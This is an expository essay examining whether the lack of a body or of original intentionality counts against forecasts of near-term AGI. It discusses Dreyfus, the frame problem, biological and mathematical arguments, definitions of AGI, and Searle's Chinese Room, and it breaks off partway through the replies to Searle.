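# Embodiment and intentionality as objections to near-term AGI

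## The objection, its terms and its two strengths

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and depth of human abilities. Many of the people building AI expect it within a few years, and some think it has already arrived. One group of critics thinks these forecasters are wrong about what intelligence requires. Some of them argue that today's systems lack *embodiment*, a body to learn with, and others that the systems lack *intentionality*, because their words and internal states are not really about anything. Either way, the critics conclude that a system with a gap that large cannot be close to general intelligence.

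The forecasts in question put AGI within a few years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was still "comfortable" in September 2026 with a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI in two to three years, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, summarising their argument for the University of California, adds that they consider many qualities of human cognition inessential to general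 intelligence.

The computer scientist Peter Denning has written a book about what he considers Alan Turing's two mistakes: believing that intelligence can exist without a body, and believing that machines will be able to think. Denning argues that every word gets its meaning from tacit knowledge that people carry in their bodies, while language models handle only the words. He concludes that human-level AGI is impossible in principle, according to Rambler's *Раскрыта черта ИИ, которая не даст ему сравняться с человеческим разумом*, a Russian news article on the book.

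### What the words mean

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text. The leading models now also learn from images and sound, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

*Embodiment* means having a body that senses and acts in an environment, so that actions change what the system senses next. A model trained only on videos of people pouring water lacks this, because it cannot tilt a jug and see what happens. The environment need not be physical. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, accept a virtual one, as long as the system's sensing and movement give it something like a person's experience of the world. They also remark that researchers do not generally count programs that play video games as embodied, although such programs constantly act in worlds with their own laws of physics. The boundary of the concept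 is therefore unclear. For example, a software agent navigating a website changes what it senses next by acting, but it has nothing much like a body.

In philosophy, *intentionality* means aboutness. The belief that the kettle is on is about a kettle, and its content is that the kettle is on. The word is misleading because aboutness has no special connection with doing things on purpose. An intention to make tea has intentionality because it is about tea, but so do a memory of tea and a doubt about whether there is any left. Intentionality also differs in meaning from consciousness, which is having experiences. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and a low mood can be vivid without being about anything in particular. Philosophers disagree over how closely aboutness and experience depend on each other.

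Philosophers also distinguish original from derived intentionality. Ink on a page can be about Paris, but only because readers take it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A reader's thought about Paris has original intentionality because it is about Paris in its own right. Critics usually argue that a language model's sentences, like the ink, have only derived intentionality.

*Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, made through the senses, action or some other causal route. The standard illustration is Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind. Her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into her palm while Keller felt water running over her hand. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, retells the scene to argue that Keller tied the word to a sensation and not just to other words. Thorbecke also grants that language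 models are far more grounded than early doubters expected.

Critics often raise the two objections together because sensing and handling things is the obvious way to ground a symbol, that is, to give it meaning. A critic may therefore want an AI to have a body mainly so that its symbols mean something. But someone can hold one objection without the other. If John Searle was right that running a program never amounts to understanding, putting the program in a robot would not help. Someone with no worries about meaning might still think that a system without hands will learn too slowly.

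The ideas of building machine intelligence with a body and without one both go back to Turing. In a 1948 paper, *Intelligent Machinery*, he imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled by a remote computer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing proposed working instead on a "brain" more or less without a body, and listed games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable fields. Two years later he described a similar pair of options, starting with abstract activities such as chess or giving a machine the best available sense organs and teaching it English, and recommended trying both. In 1948 Turing saw practicality as a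 reason to do without a body, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and many roboticists since have argued the opposite.

### The argument in three steps

Written out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. General intelligence needs X, where X is a body, or states with real content of their own.
2. Current AI systems lack X.
3. Nobody will supply X soon.

Therefore AGI is not near.

The first step can be read in two ways. The *necessity claim* is that no system could be generally intelligent without X. The *practical claim* is that a route without X may exist, but nobody will find it or follow it in practice. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) leave both possibilities open in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, writing that physical embodiment may be necessary for acquiring the world knowledge some cognitive tasks require, or may be only one path to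 success on them.

Tan and Jaiswal choose the stronger reading. They concede that existing systems have reached human level in many separate intellectual abilities without a body, but deny that general intelligence can emerge that way. A remark by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is closer to the weaker reading: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes it alongside several other researchers' reasons for trying a different approach. The remark is about methods, and someone can doubt language models without accepting either objection. Tan and Jaiswal themselves point out that LeCun said little about embodiment when he wrote about world models (internal representations that let a system predict how a situation will change).

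Neither reading implies a date for AGI. If a body is necessary, it must come before AGI, but a laboratory could give a capable model a good enough body in 2027, and AGI would still be possible in 2028. The practical claim is weaker and so easier to defend, but it is harder to turn into a prediction, because AGI could arrive after someone supplies the body or after someone finds a way to do without one. A critic who relies on this claim has to argue that neither will happen within the forecast period.

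Denning's position, "impossible in principle", also depends on the third step. It rules out every date only by including that step in its strongest form, that nobody will ever supply X, and this needs its own support. Rambler reports two reasons. The first is that a computer can work only on physically encoded information, and tacit knowledge does not survive the encoding. The second is that science has almost no idea how people store tacit knowledge, so nobody can begin to transfer it. The first reason, if sound, supports "never". The second describes the present state of research, and a training process might produce such knowledge without anyone understanding it first. Denning in fact expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read, though he thinks it will fall short of human general intelligence.

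Other writers argue for the third step directly, and they tend to work on robots. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that speakers at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 put AI for the physical world at least five years behind language models. They blamed scarce data, small models and fragmented technical systems. One of them, Zhang Jianzhong, runs a company that makes the chips larger models would need, so the point about small models calls for some caution. If the gap stayed at exactly five years, embodied systems would reach the present level of language models in 2031. That is two or three years later than Hassabis's date, a real but modest disagreement that matters only if AGI depends on progress in robotics.

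Brooks is more pessimistic in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, arguing that the current generation of humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps many billions, being spent on their training. This supports a conclusion about AGI only if general intelligence requires dexterity in particular, since a robot with clumsy hands still has a body.

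### What counts as AGI

How much these objections matter depends on how AGI is defined. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles for a good one. Two of these bear on the objections. One is that a definition should concern cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones; physical skills make a system more general, but AGI does not require them. The other is that it should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way. They define "Competent AGI" as a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

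Under this definition, a critic has to show that a system will fail at cognitive tasks because it has no body or because its words have only borrowed meaning. Pointing out the lack is not enough. The claim that the system will fail is much more testable, but some defenders of the intentionality objection never meant to make it, because they hold that a machine could do everything right and still understand nothing.

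*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models are now old, but the pattern of lost marks is still instructive. The worst result was a zero for storing new long-term memories. Neither model lost marks for lacking a body, because the test deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

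Hendrycks and colleagues built their list on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones. The theory therefore did not require them to leave physical abilities out. They did keep some questions about the physical world, such as a visual reasoning question about the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. If learning without a body leaves a gap in a system's thinking, the system ought to do badly on questions like that.

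A newer definition from Google DeepMind is harder to classify. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties and, like Morris and colleagues, judge a system on what it accomplishes. One faculty is "generation", the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, motor movements and computer control. Whether a system with no robot could pass would depend on how the testers weighted motor movements.

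Company leaders often mean something narrower by AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years. His description of it, quoted in R&D World, covers almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. The most demanding standard is "Replacement AI", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They treat it as separate from AGI. Two people who agree on every fact about robots could still give dates years apart if one means Brockman's system and the other means Replacement AI.

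Hassabis has defined AGI both with and without physical abilities in a single year. In January, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he required all the cognitive capabilities humans have, up to inventing a theory like general relativity, and added "physical intelligence". He put that five to ten years away. In October he forecast AGI in two to three years, and the definition he gave then mentioned only cognitive abilities. The change in definition may explain only part of the difference, because his forecasts were also getting shorter over the same months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in May he forecast around 2030. The obstacles he named that spring were continual learning, memory and reasoning, and he did not mention a body.

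The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with the January version, including its definition, and predicts that AGI will not arrive this decade. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which leaves out physical skills.

The best-known test that requires a body is the coffee test. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once said he thought no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop on milestones for the field, turned the remark into a test with rules. The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The task was chosen partly for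 economic reasons. Anyone who only wanted coffee would build a coffee maker into the robot, so the sensible way to pass is to build a machine that can learn household jobs in general. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats the test as a special case of a 2005 proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson to judge machines by whether they could do the jobs people do.

A system without a body automatically fails the coffee test, however well it thinks. If AGI is defined to include passing the test, the first step of the argument is true by definition, and we learn nothing about minds from it. A robot may also spill the coffee because its fingers are poorly built or because it doesn't understand well how liquids behave. The test counts both as failures, but only the second would be evidence that the robot's intelligence was lacking.

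Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the reply that all this is robotics and not AGI. They answer that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too, leaving only abstract planning. This shows that the boundary is arbitrary, but not that a mind needs a body. Their better argument is that even abstract planning depends on physical understanding. A system cannot plan a workable route through a building unless it understands what makes a route workable, including how much headroom there is and how much weight the floor will bear. Whether a system could learn such things without ever moving through a building is a question about thinking, and it remains open under every definition of AGI.

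## The philosophical case that intelligence needs a body

Most people can judge whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase, but few could write down how they do it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that all intelligent behaviour depends on this kind of know-how, and that only a creature with a body can have it. Computers at the time were good at logic and bad at recognising patterns such as speech. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to match the flexibility of the human brain long before that of human senses and limbs. Dreyfus suspected this order was impossible, because abstract thought might develop from perception and movement and be unable to work without them.

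### Skilled coping and the frame problem

Dreyfus started from how people acquire skills. A learner driver consciously follows rules and drives clumsily. With practice, the driver stops thinking about the rules and drives better. Dreyfus thought that the expert has replaced the rules with something more flexible, rather than learning to follow them faster and unconsciously. He imagined someone waving a hand about at random and happening to touch an object. To touch it again, the person only has to repeat the movement, without solving the equations a physicist could use to describe it.

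Dreyfus came to call this ability skilful coping. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in arguing that learning and skilled action can be explained without any representations in the mind or brain. Someone who knows a city well sees its streets differently than a visitor does, rather than consulting a mental list of facts about them.

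For AI, this creates a problem of relevance. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes the *frame problem*, which arises when a program keeps a description of the world and something in the world changes. The program has to work out, without checking every stored fact, which ones may now be false.

He gives the example of a teacher who is writing on the blackboard when the room gets too warm, so she opens a window. A program in her place would hold thousands of facts about the room: the window is shut, chalk dust is in the corners, the desks have marks on them, and the board has a sentence on it. Opening the window will change the temperature, and may also change the noise level and move any loose papers. The sentence on the board will stay the same, but the program needs a rule or a check to establish that.

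Checking every fact after every event takes too long, and it takes longer the more facts the program stores. Programmers could instead write rules about which events leave which facts unchanged, but they would need endlessly many, and most would have exceptions. For example, writing "open the windows" on the board doesn't affect the windows unless a pupil reads it and opens them. Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, which he called frames, each with a list of what normally matters. A program with a frame for lessons still has to recognise that this is a lesson and not an exam or a fire drill. To do that, it must identify the relevant features of the scene, and if it uses another frame to find them, it has the same problem choosing that frame.

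The teacher avoids all this. She has learned to ignore the chalk dust, and when the room is hot she feels drawn to open the window. She treats everything as unchanged except the few things experience has taught her to look at. Her body matters because heat makes her uncomfortable and her arms can reach the window. A programmer could attach a label such as "heat is bad" to the program's facts, but Dreyfus thought this would only add one more fact.

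A harder case is one where the relevant fact comes from outside the situation. In the 1972 book, Dreyfus gives the example of betting on horses. A program might do quite well using each horse's age, jockey and past results, but a human bettor might also read in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and for once bet against what the past results suggest. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who worked out this part of the example, pointed out that nobody would have listed "grief makes people do less than their best" as a fact about horse racing, because it bears on countless other things.

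Dreyfus admitted that this ability can seem magical. He found a possible explanation in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's research on how rabbits recognize smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs and finds a carrot, this strengthens connections in the part of its brain that handles smell. The next time it meets the smell, activity there settles into a pattern that reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit, roughly "something to eat". Learning a new smell also shifts all the other patterns, so the rabbit has no store of separate facts to search.

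Dreyfus did not object to Freeman's having programmed his model on a computer. But he thought that for things to matter to a program as they matter to people, it would also need a cultural background and a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He thought such a project had no chance in the real world. In 1972, though, he had seen no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, as long as its components were sufficiently like human ones. His prediction that nobody will supply a body is therefore a judgement about engineering, separate from his claim that intelligence necessarily needs one.

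Dreyfus also did not think that just any body would do. Brooks's insect-like robots of the 1980s kept no internal map and reacted directly to their sensors. He said they avoided the frame problem only because they responded to a small, fixed set of features.

### What carries over to trained networks

Most of this criticism was of programs whose facts and rules people had written by hand. A neural network contains no such list. Training adjusts a very large number of connection strengths, a great many of which affect each output, so a network is more like Freeman's rabbit than like Minsky's frames. The regress arises only if a program has to look up which facts to look up, and a network doesn't do this. Networks without bodies also later learned to recognise speech, one of the 1972 book's main examples of a skill that requires a body.

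In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed neural networks as possible evidence that a system can behave intelligently without a theory of the world. Their new worry was about generalisation, meaning how a network extends what it has learned to cases it has not met. Take the sequence 2, 4, 8. Someone who doubles each number will continue with 16, and someone who adds 2, then 4, then 6 will continue with 14. Neither is wrong, but people mostly share a sense of which continuation is natural. A network that gives an odd answer may have generalised well, but from a different pattern in the examples.

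Designers can build a network to consider only sensible generalisations, but it then relies on their judgement of what is sensible, which may not fit the next context. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network learning human-like associations from its own experience would have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body, including its "vulnerability to injury".

This worry does apply to today's systems. But the brothers considered only two sources for a network's sense of what is reasonable, its trainers and its own life in a body. Language models have a third, an enormous amount of writing by people who have bodies and have already picked out what matters to them. A model that learns to continue their sentences has to generalise roughly as they did. It can explain why a bereaved jockey might ride badly, although nobody coded grief as relevant to horse racing. The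 philosophical argument does not settle whether this sense of relevance holds in situations that nobody has written about, which is a question for experiments.

Another part of the original argument still holds in a different form. The teacher's feel for her classroom improves every day she works in it. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, point out that a language model learns in one long, expensive phase, and that using it afterward doesn't change its connection strengths. People differ from language models in this respect, but the remedy is learning that continues during use, which a system might have without a body.

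### A stake in staying alive

A more radical argument comes from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that general intelligence requires an agent with goals of its own, and that only organisms have these. An organism constantly makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive, a process theorists in this tradition call autopoiesis. If it stops, it dies, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it regardless of what anyone else thinks. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal only because somebody gave it one, and adding arms and better sensors would not change that.

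Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman connect goals to intelligence through *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent trying to get something done. A screwdriver turns screws, but it also opens paint tins and wedges doors. Nobody could finish the list, because the uses depend on what else is to hand and what somebody wants, including objects and wants that do not exist yet. Their argument then runs as follows:

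1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list those uses in advance or deduce them from a description of the object.
3. An algorithm can handle only possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. So no algorithm has general intelligence.

The third step looks the weakest. It is true of any language model in one sense, because every output is a string of symbols from a fixed set. But those strings include a description of every use for a screwdriver that anyone will ever write down. English novelists also work with a fixed alphabet and still write new books. The system has to find the good possibilities among the useless ones, and nobody being able to list them beforehand does not show that it can't.

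Roli and his co-authors could answer that a use is good only relative to a goal, so a system with no goals of its own cannot tell good uses from bad ones. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject this. They argue that staying alive is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing world, and that intelligence developed because the goal was so hard to meet. A hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could also produce intelligence. They would even call a program intelligent if it cared about nothing and only followed instructions, as long as it achieved its goals effectively.

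If AGI is defined only by performance, borrowed goals are good enough unless they make a system perform worse. A system that never wants anything might, for instance, be poor at choosing which problem to work on. But the biological argument alone does not establish that such a system would fail at any task. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also limit their conclusion to AI within its current algorithmic framework, which leaves room for artificial life of some other kind.

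Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar verdict from mathematics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They start from the claim that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems keep changing how they behave, so past data is a poor guide to what they will do next. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can build a mathematical model of them that would run on a computer. Even if that is right about brains, it rules out AGI only if a machine has to copy the brain to match human abilities. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their nervous systems, so Landgrebe and Smith have to show that general intelligence, unlike chess, requires such a model. If they succeed, a robot body will not help, since the robot will still run on a computer.

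### Thinking and the state of the body

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more cautiously in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind over-optimistic forecasts. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. People who believe this tend to expect human-level AI once computers match the brain's processing power and someone writes the right software. If intelligence also depends on the body, that comparison is incomplete and the resulting dates will be too early. Mitchell thinks that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense depend on one another, and that it is far from clear anyone could separate them.

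Cognitive intelligence can be separated from physical intelligence to some extent, since programs without bodies now do a great deal of intellectual work at a human level, as even Tan and Jaiswal concede. Mitchell's claim must therefore be that the separation is only partial, so a system without physical intelligence will eventually show a gap in its thinking. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume a clean separation, but it does not show that such a separation is impossible, and Mitchell did not say it was.

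Neuroscientists have tried to say more exactly what the body contributes. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's internal state, such as hunger, temperature and blood sugar. The same five researchers, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, published their case in *Neuron* in April 2026.

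Kadambi and colleagues' standard example is a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" They say a person who hears this registers where they are sitting, how a hand would grip the salt shaker, how to pass it, and that the question is really a request. They argue that a language model does none of this and only labels and classifies. They also think that signals from inside the body differ in kind from those another camera or microphone would provide. The brightness of a room can vary widely without harm, but body temperature has to stay within a narrow range, so an organism must predict it precisely and control it.

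Much of this evidence is about how people understand things, however, and it does not show that a system must understand a request for salt in the same way to understand it at all. The stronger part of the proposal is about engineering. In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi says that current AI systems have no built-in disincentives. A system that had to keep its own internal variables steady might take more care in unfamiliar situations and ask for information instead of guessing. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents helped each other only when each agent's internal state was linked to the other's.

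McNulty reports that the researchers do not think future systems have to replicate human neurobiology, and their proposals include simulated tasks in which a model regulates internal variables. If such regulation is enough, a developer could add internal embodiment in software, perhaps quite soon. Someone like Roli would object that a program has no stake in a number its designers programmed it to keep steady.

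### What the known examples can prove

The simplest argument that intelligence needs a body is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have one. Fellous and colleagues make this argument and add that intelligent behaviour forms a continuum from octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to humans. They hypothesise that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

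The argument depends partly on their broad definition of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Nothing without a body could meet that definition, however well it reasoned.

Even with a neutral definition of intelligence, the observation that intelligent creatures have bodies does little to show that intelligence requires one. Every intelligent creature that evolved would have a body whether or not general intelligence requires one, because natural selection works on organisms, and an organism without a body cannot eat or breed. The observation therefore has a likelihood of 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

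Studying more species would not show whether intelligence needs a body. The octopus and human lines separated before either had a complex brain, so we might learn something about intelligence in general from a feature that both minds share, provided that evolution itself doesn't require that feature. Evolution does require a body, so octopuses and humans would both have one whether or not intelligence needs it.

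Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that human intelligence is a sample of one, and so counts a property as a requirement only if any general intelligence would need it, not merely because people have it. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. Part of Bakshi's own case for grounding is that people build their concepts out of sensing and moving, which is the sort of fact the rule is supposed to exclude. To pass the test, a critic needs to explain what a body does for thinking and why nothing else could do it. Dreyfus and Roli et al. both offer such explanations, which makes their arguments more useful than the bare observation about animals.

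Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, weaken the idea that human intelligence sets the standard. They describe chimpanzees that shape a tool before using it and crows that solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, and they conclude that human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many other animals. Complex language, especially written language, sets people apart because it allows whole communities to build up knowledge that no individual could. If intelligence comes in several varieties, a system that does not find the same things significant as people do might still be intelligent in its own way, which is a fair reply to the demand for a humanlike body.

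This is only a partial reply, because most definitions of AGI use human performance as the measure, and a strange intelligence might do badly on tasks that depend on human concerns. Pothos and Widdows themselves list embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness as the four ingredients that, together with language, produce the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories. They think chatbots currently lack a body and, apparently, awareness.

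The known examples give the practical claim some support. Living in a body is the only approach known for certain to have produced general intelligence, so an engineer who takes it knows that it can work. How much this matters depends on how far AI without a body has already come. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. But a simulated general intelligence that did every cognitive task as well as a person would count as AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition.

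### Grounding without a body

The most direct reply to the claim that intelligence needs a body comes from Ma and Narayanan, who argue that intelligence needs grounding instead. A body is one way to ground symbols, but they think a digital environment can do it too. They compare five existing definitions of intelligence, settle on four properties, and ask whether each one needs a body.

- *Motivation.* An agent has to rank some states of its environment above others. Symbols alone contain no such ranking, so it has to come from outside them. A body is one possible source among others.
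- *Prediction.* Ma and Narayanan think this needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistical patterns.
- *Understanding of causes.* The agent must act, see what changes and adjust. This requires an environment with consistent rules, which a digital one can have.
- *Learning from experience.* The agent must tell better states from worse ones and find its way towards the better ones. Programs have done this in chess and Go, and have discovered new mathematical algorithms, without physical bodies.

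Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that roams the internet, storing files as its memory and writing programs as tools. A cooperative human sets it a goal, such as making a certain amount of money in a fixed time, and the agent looks for ways to do so. It might sell bug fixes or data processing, or build a small piece of software and charge for access. It then compares the returns and does more of whatever pays best. They argue that such an agent, if built well enough, could complete tasks as complex as those its human partner could.

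The agent still relies on someone with a body, though. A human transfers the money, passes identity checks and gets past the tests that websites use to block bots. Ma and Narayanan stipulate that all the ideas must come from the agent, which reasonably separates its thinking from the human's tasks. Their list of properties raises a more serious doubt. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Many definitions of AGI are stricter, and a system with no feel for how objects behave would lose marks even on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

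They make another concession that matters more for forecasts. In reply to the objection that digital environments carry too little information, they call this a practical limit, not a theoretical one. They say AI will probably arise first from embodiment because a consistent simulated environment is so hard to build. So two of the clearest opponents of the claim that intelligence needs a body accept a practical version of it. Their reason fits awkwardly with their own example, the internet, which already exists and doesn't have to be simulated.

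Much of the resistance to the necessity claim comes from *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads a creature to protect itself and avoid the cause in future. If functionalists are right, silicon could support a mind as well as neurons could. But a mind might still need some of what a body does. If thirst is partly a matter of keeping water levels steady, a system that keeps nothing steady is not thirsty, whatever hardware it runs on. A functionalist can therefore accept most of what Kadambi and colleagues say and disagree only with someone who insists that a mind needs living tissue.

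A functionalist also has little reason to insist that the body be physical. An agent can have *virtual embodiment*, which means acting through a simulated body in a simulated environment. An agent with simulated legs on simulated ground can fall over and learn from it. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they sense and act on their surroundings, have a body with physical constraints, and keep an identity over time. Dreyfus discussed a simple case, a program called Pengi that steered a virtual player through a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. He objected that the programmers had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game and that the player learned nothing, but he did not object to the game being simulated.

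A virtual world therefore has to be rich enough to present the agent with things its designers did not foresee. If it is, the embodiment objection gives much less reason to expect AGI to arrive late, because laboratories can run simulated bodies without waiting for better robots. The internet agent is a borderline case, because it has no shape and its world has no gravity. If it counts as embodied, a laboratory could give a language model a body by giving it a web browser. Critics who don't count it have to explain what shape and gravity contribute to thinking.

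### Which arguments support necessity

Only two of these arguments, if sound, would rule out AGI on a computer. Landgrebe and Smith's applies to anything that runs as a program, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's applies to anything that is not alive or something very like it. Both would apply to a humanoid robot controlled by software as much as to a chatbot, so neither has much to do with giving AI a body. Each also depends on a disputed step about what algorithms can do.

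Dreyfus meant to show that all intelligent behaviour requires a body. After the success of trained networks, his argument better supports the narrower claim that a system must have a humanlike body, or learn from those who have one, to find the same things relevant as people do. The second option makes this a practical claim about AGI, because learning from people's writing may or may not be an adequate substitute for having a body.

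Mitchell's argument and the argument from internal bodily states also support only the practical claim. They give reasons to expect gaps in systems without bodies, and the proposals of Kadambi and colleagues suggest ways to fill some of those gaps in software. Fellous and colleagues present their conclusion as a hypothesis about what is necessary, but the examples supporting it show only that one approach works.

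## Searle's argument that programs lack intentionality

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who died in 2025, argued that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program. He assumed a program good enough to pass for a human being and argued that a machine running it would still understand nothing, so his argument does not depend on computers failing at any task.

### Original and derived intentionality

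A drinks machine in the United States contains a device that checks coins. A quarter puts the device into a certain state, and an engineer might say that this state means "quarter received". The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that the same device would work in Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same size, weight and metal as the American coin. There the same state would mean "quarter-balboa received", and an American quarter would count as a fake. The state has derived intentionality because its meaning depends on what the owners use the device for, even when nothing inside the device changes.

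A customer who looks at a coin and takes it for a quarter seems to be different. Her thought is about quarters no matter what anyone else wants to use her for, so it appears to have original intentionality. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland told Pagondiotis that he had introduced this distinction because most philosophers had taken for granted that only mental states could have original intentionality, and he wanted them to ask whether that was true.

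### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story does not say so. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

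In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch and a third, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing certain shapes back. Without his knowing, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the rules are so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

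The same people also give him stories in English, and to an outsider his answers to questions about those are equally good. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle later put the argument in three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

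1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.

So running a program is not, by itself, enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. The words "by itself" matter, because Searle did think that machines could think. He said that brains are machines, and that someone who built an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would presumably have built a thinking machine. He considered it an empirical question whether quite different chemistry could work too. He denied only that the right program would produce a mind on any hardware that could run it. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm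 to leave us drenched.

Critics reply that a program may be only a set of formal rules, but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts cause things to happen. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with a recipe: recipes are only text, text is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't give you a cake. Searle could answer that the crumbliness depends on flour and butter, and that the same recipe carried out with sand would fail. But a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess whatever the machine is made of, because it depends only on how the moves are organised. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a cake or a chess game, and the Chinese room argument does not settle this.

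### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the system as a whole understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand the Chinese story he was answering questions about.

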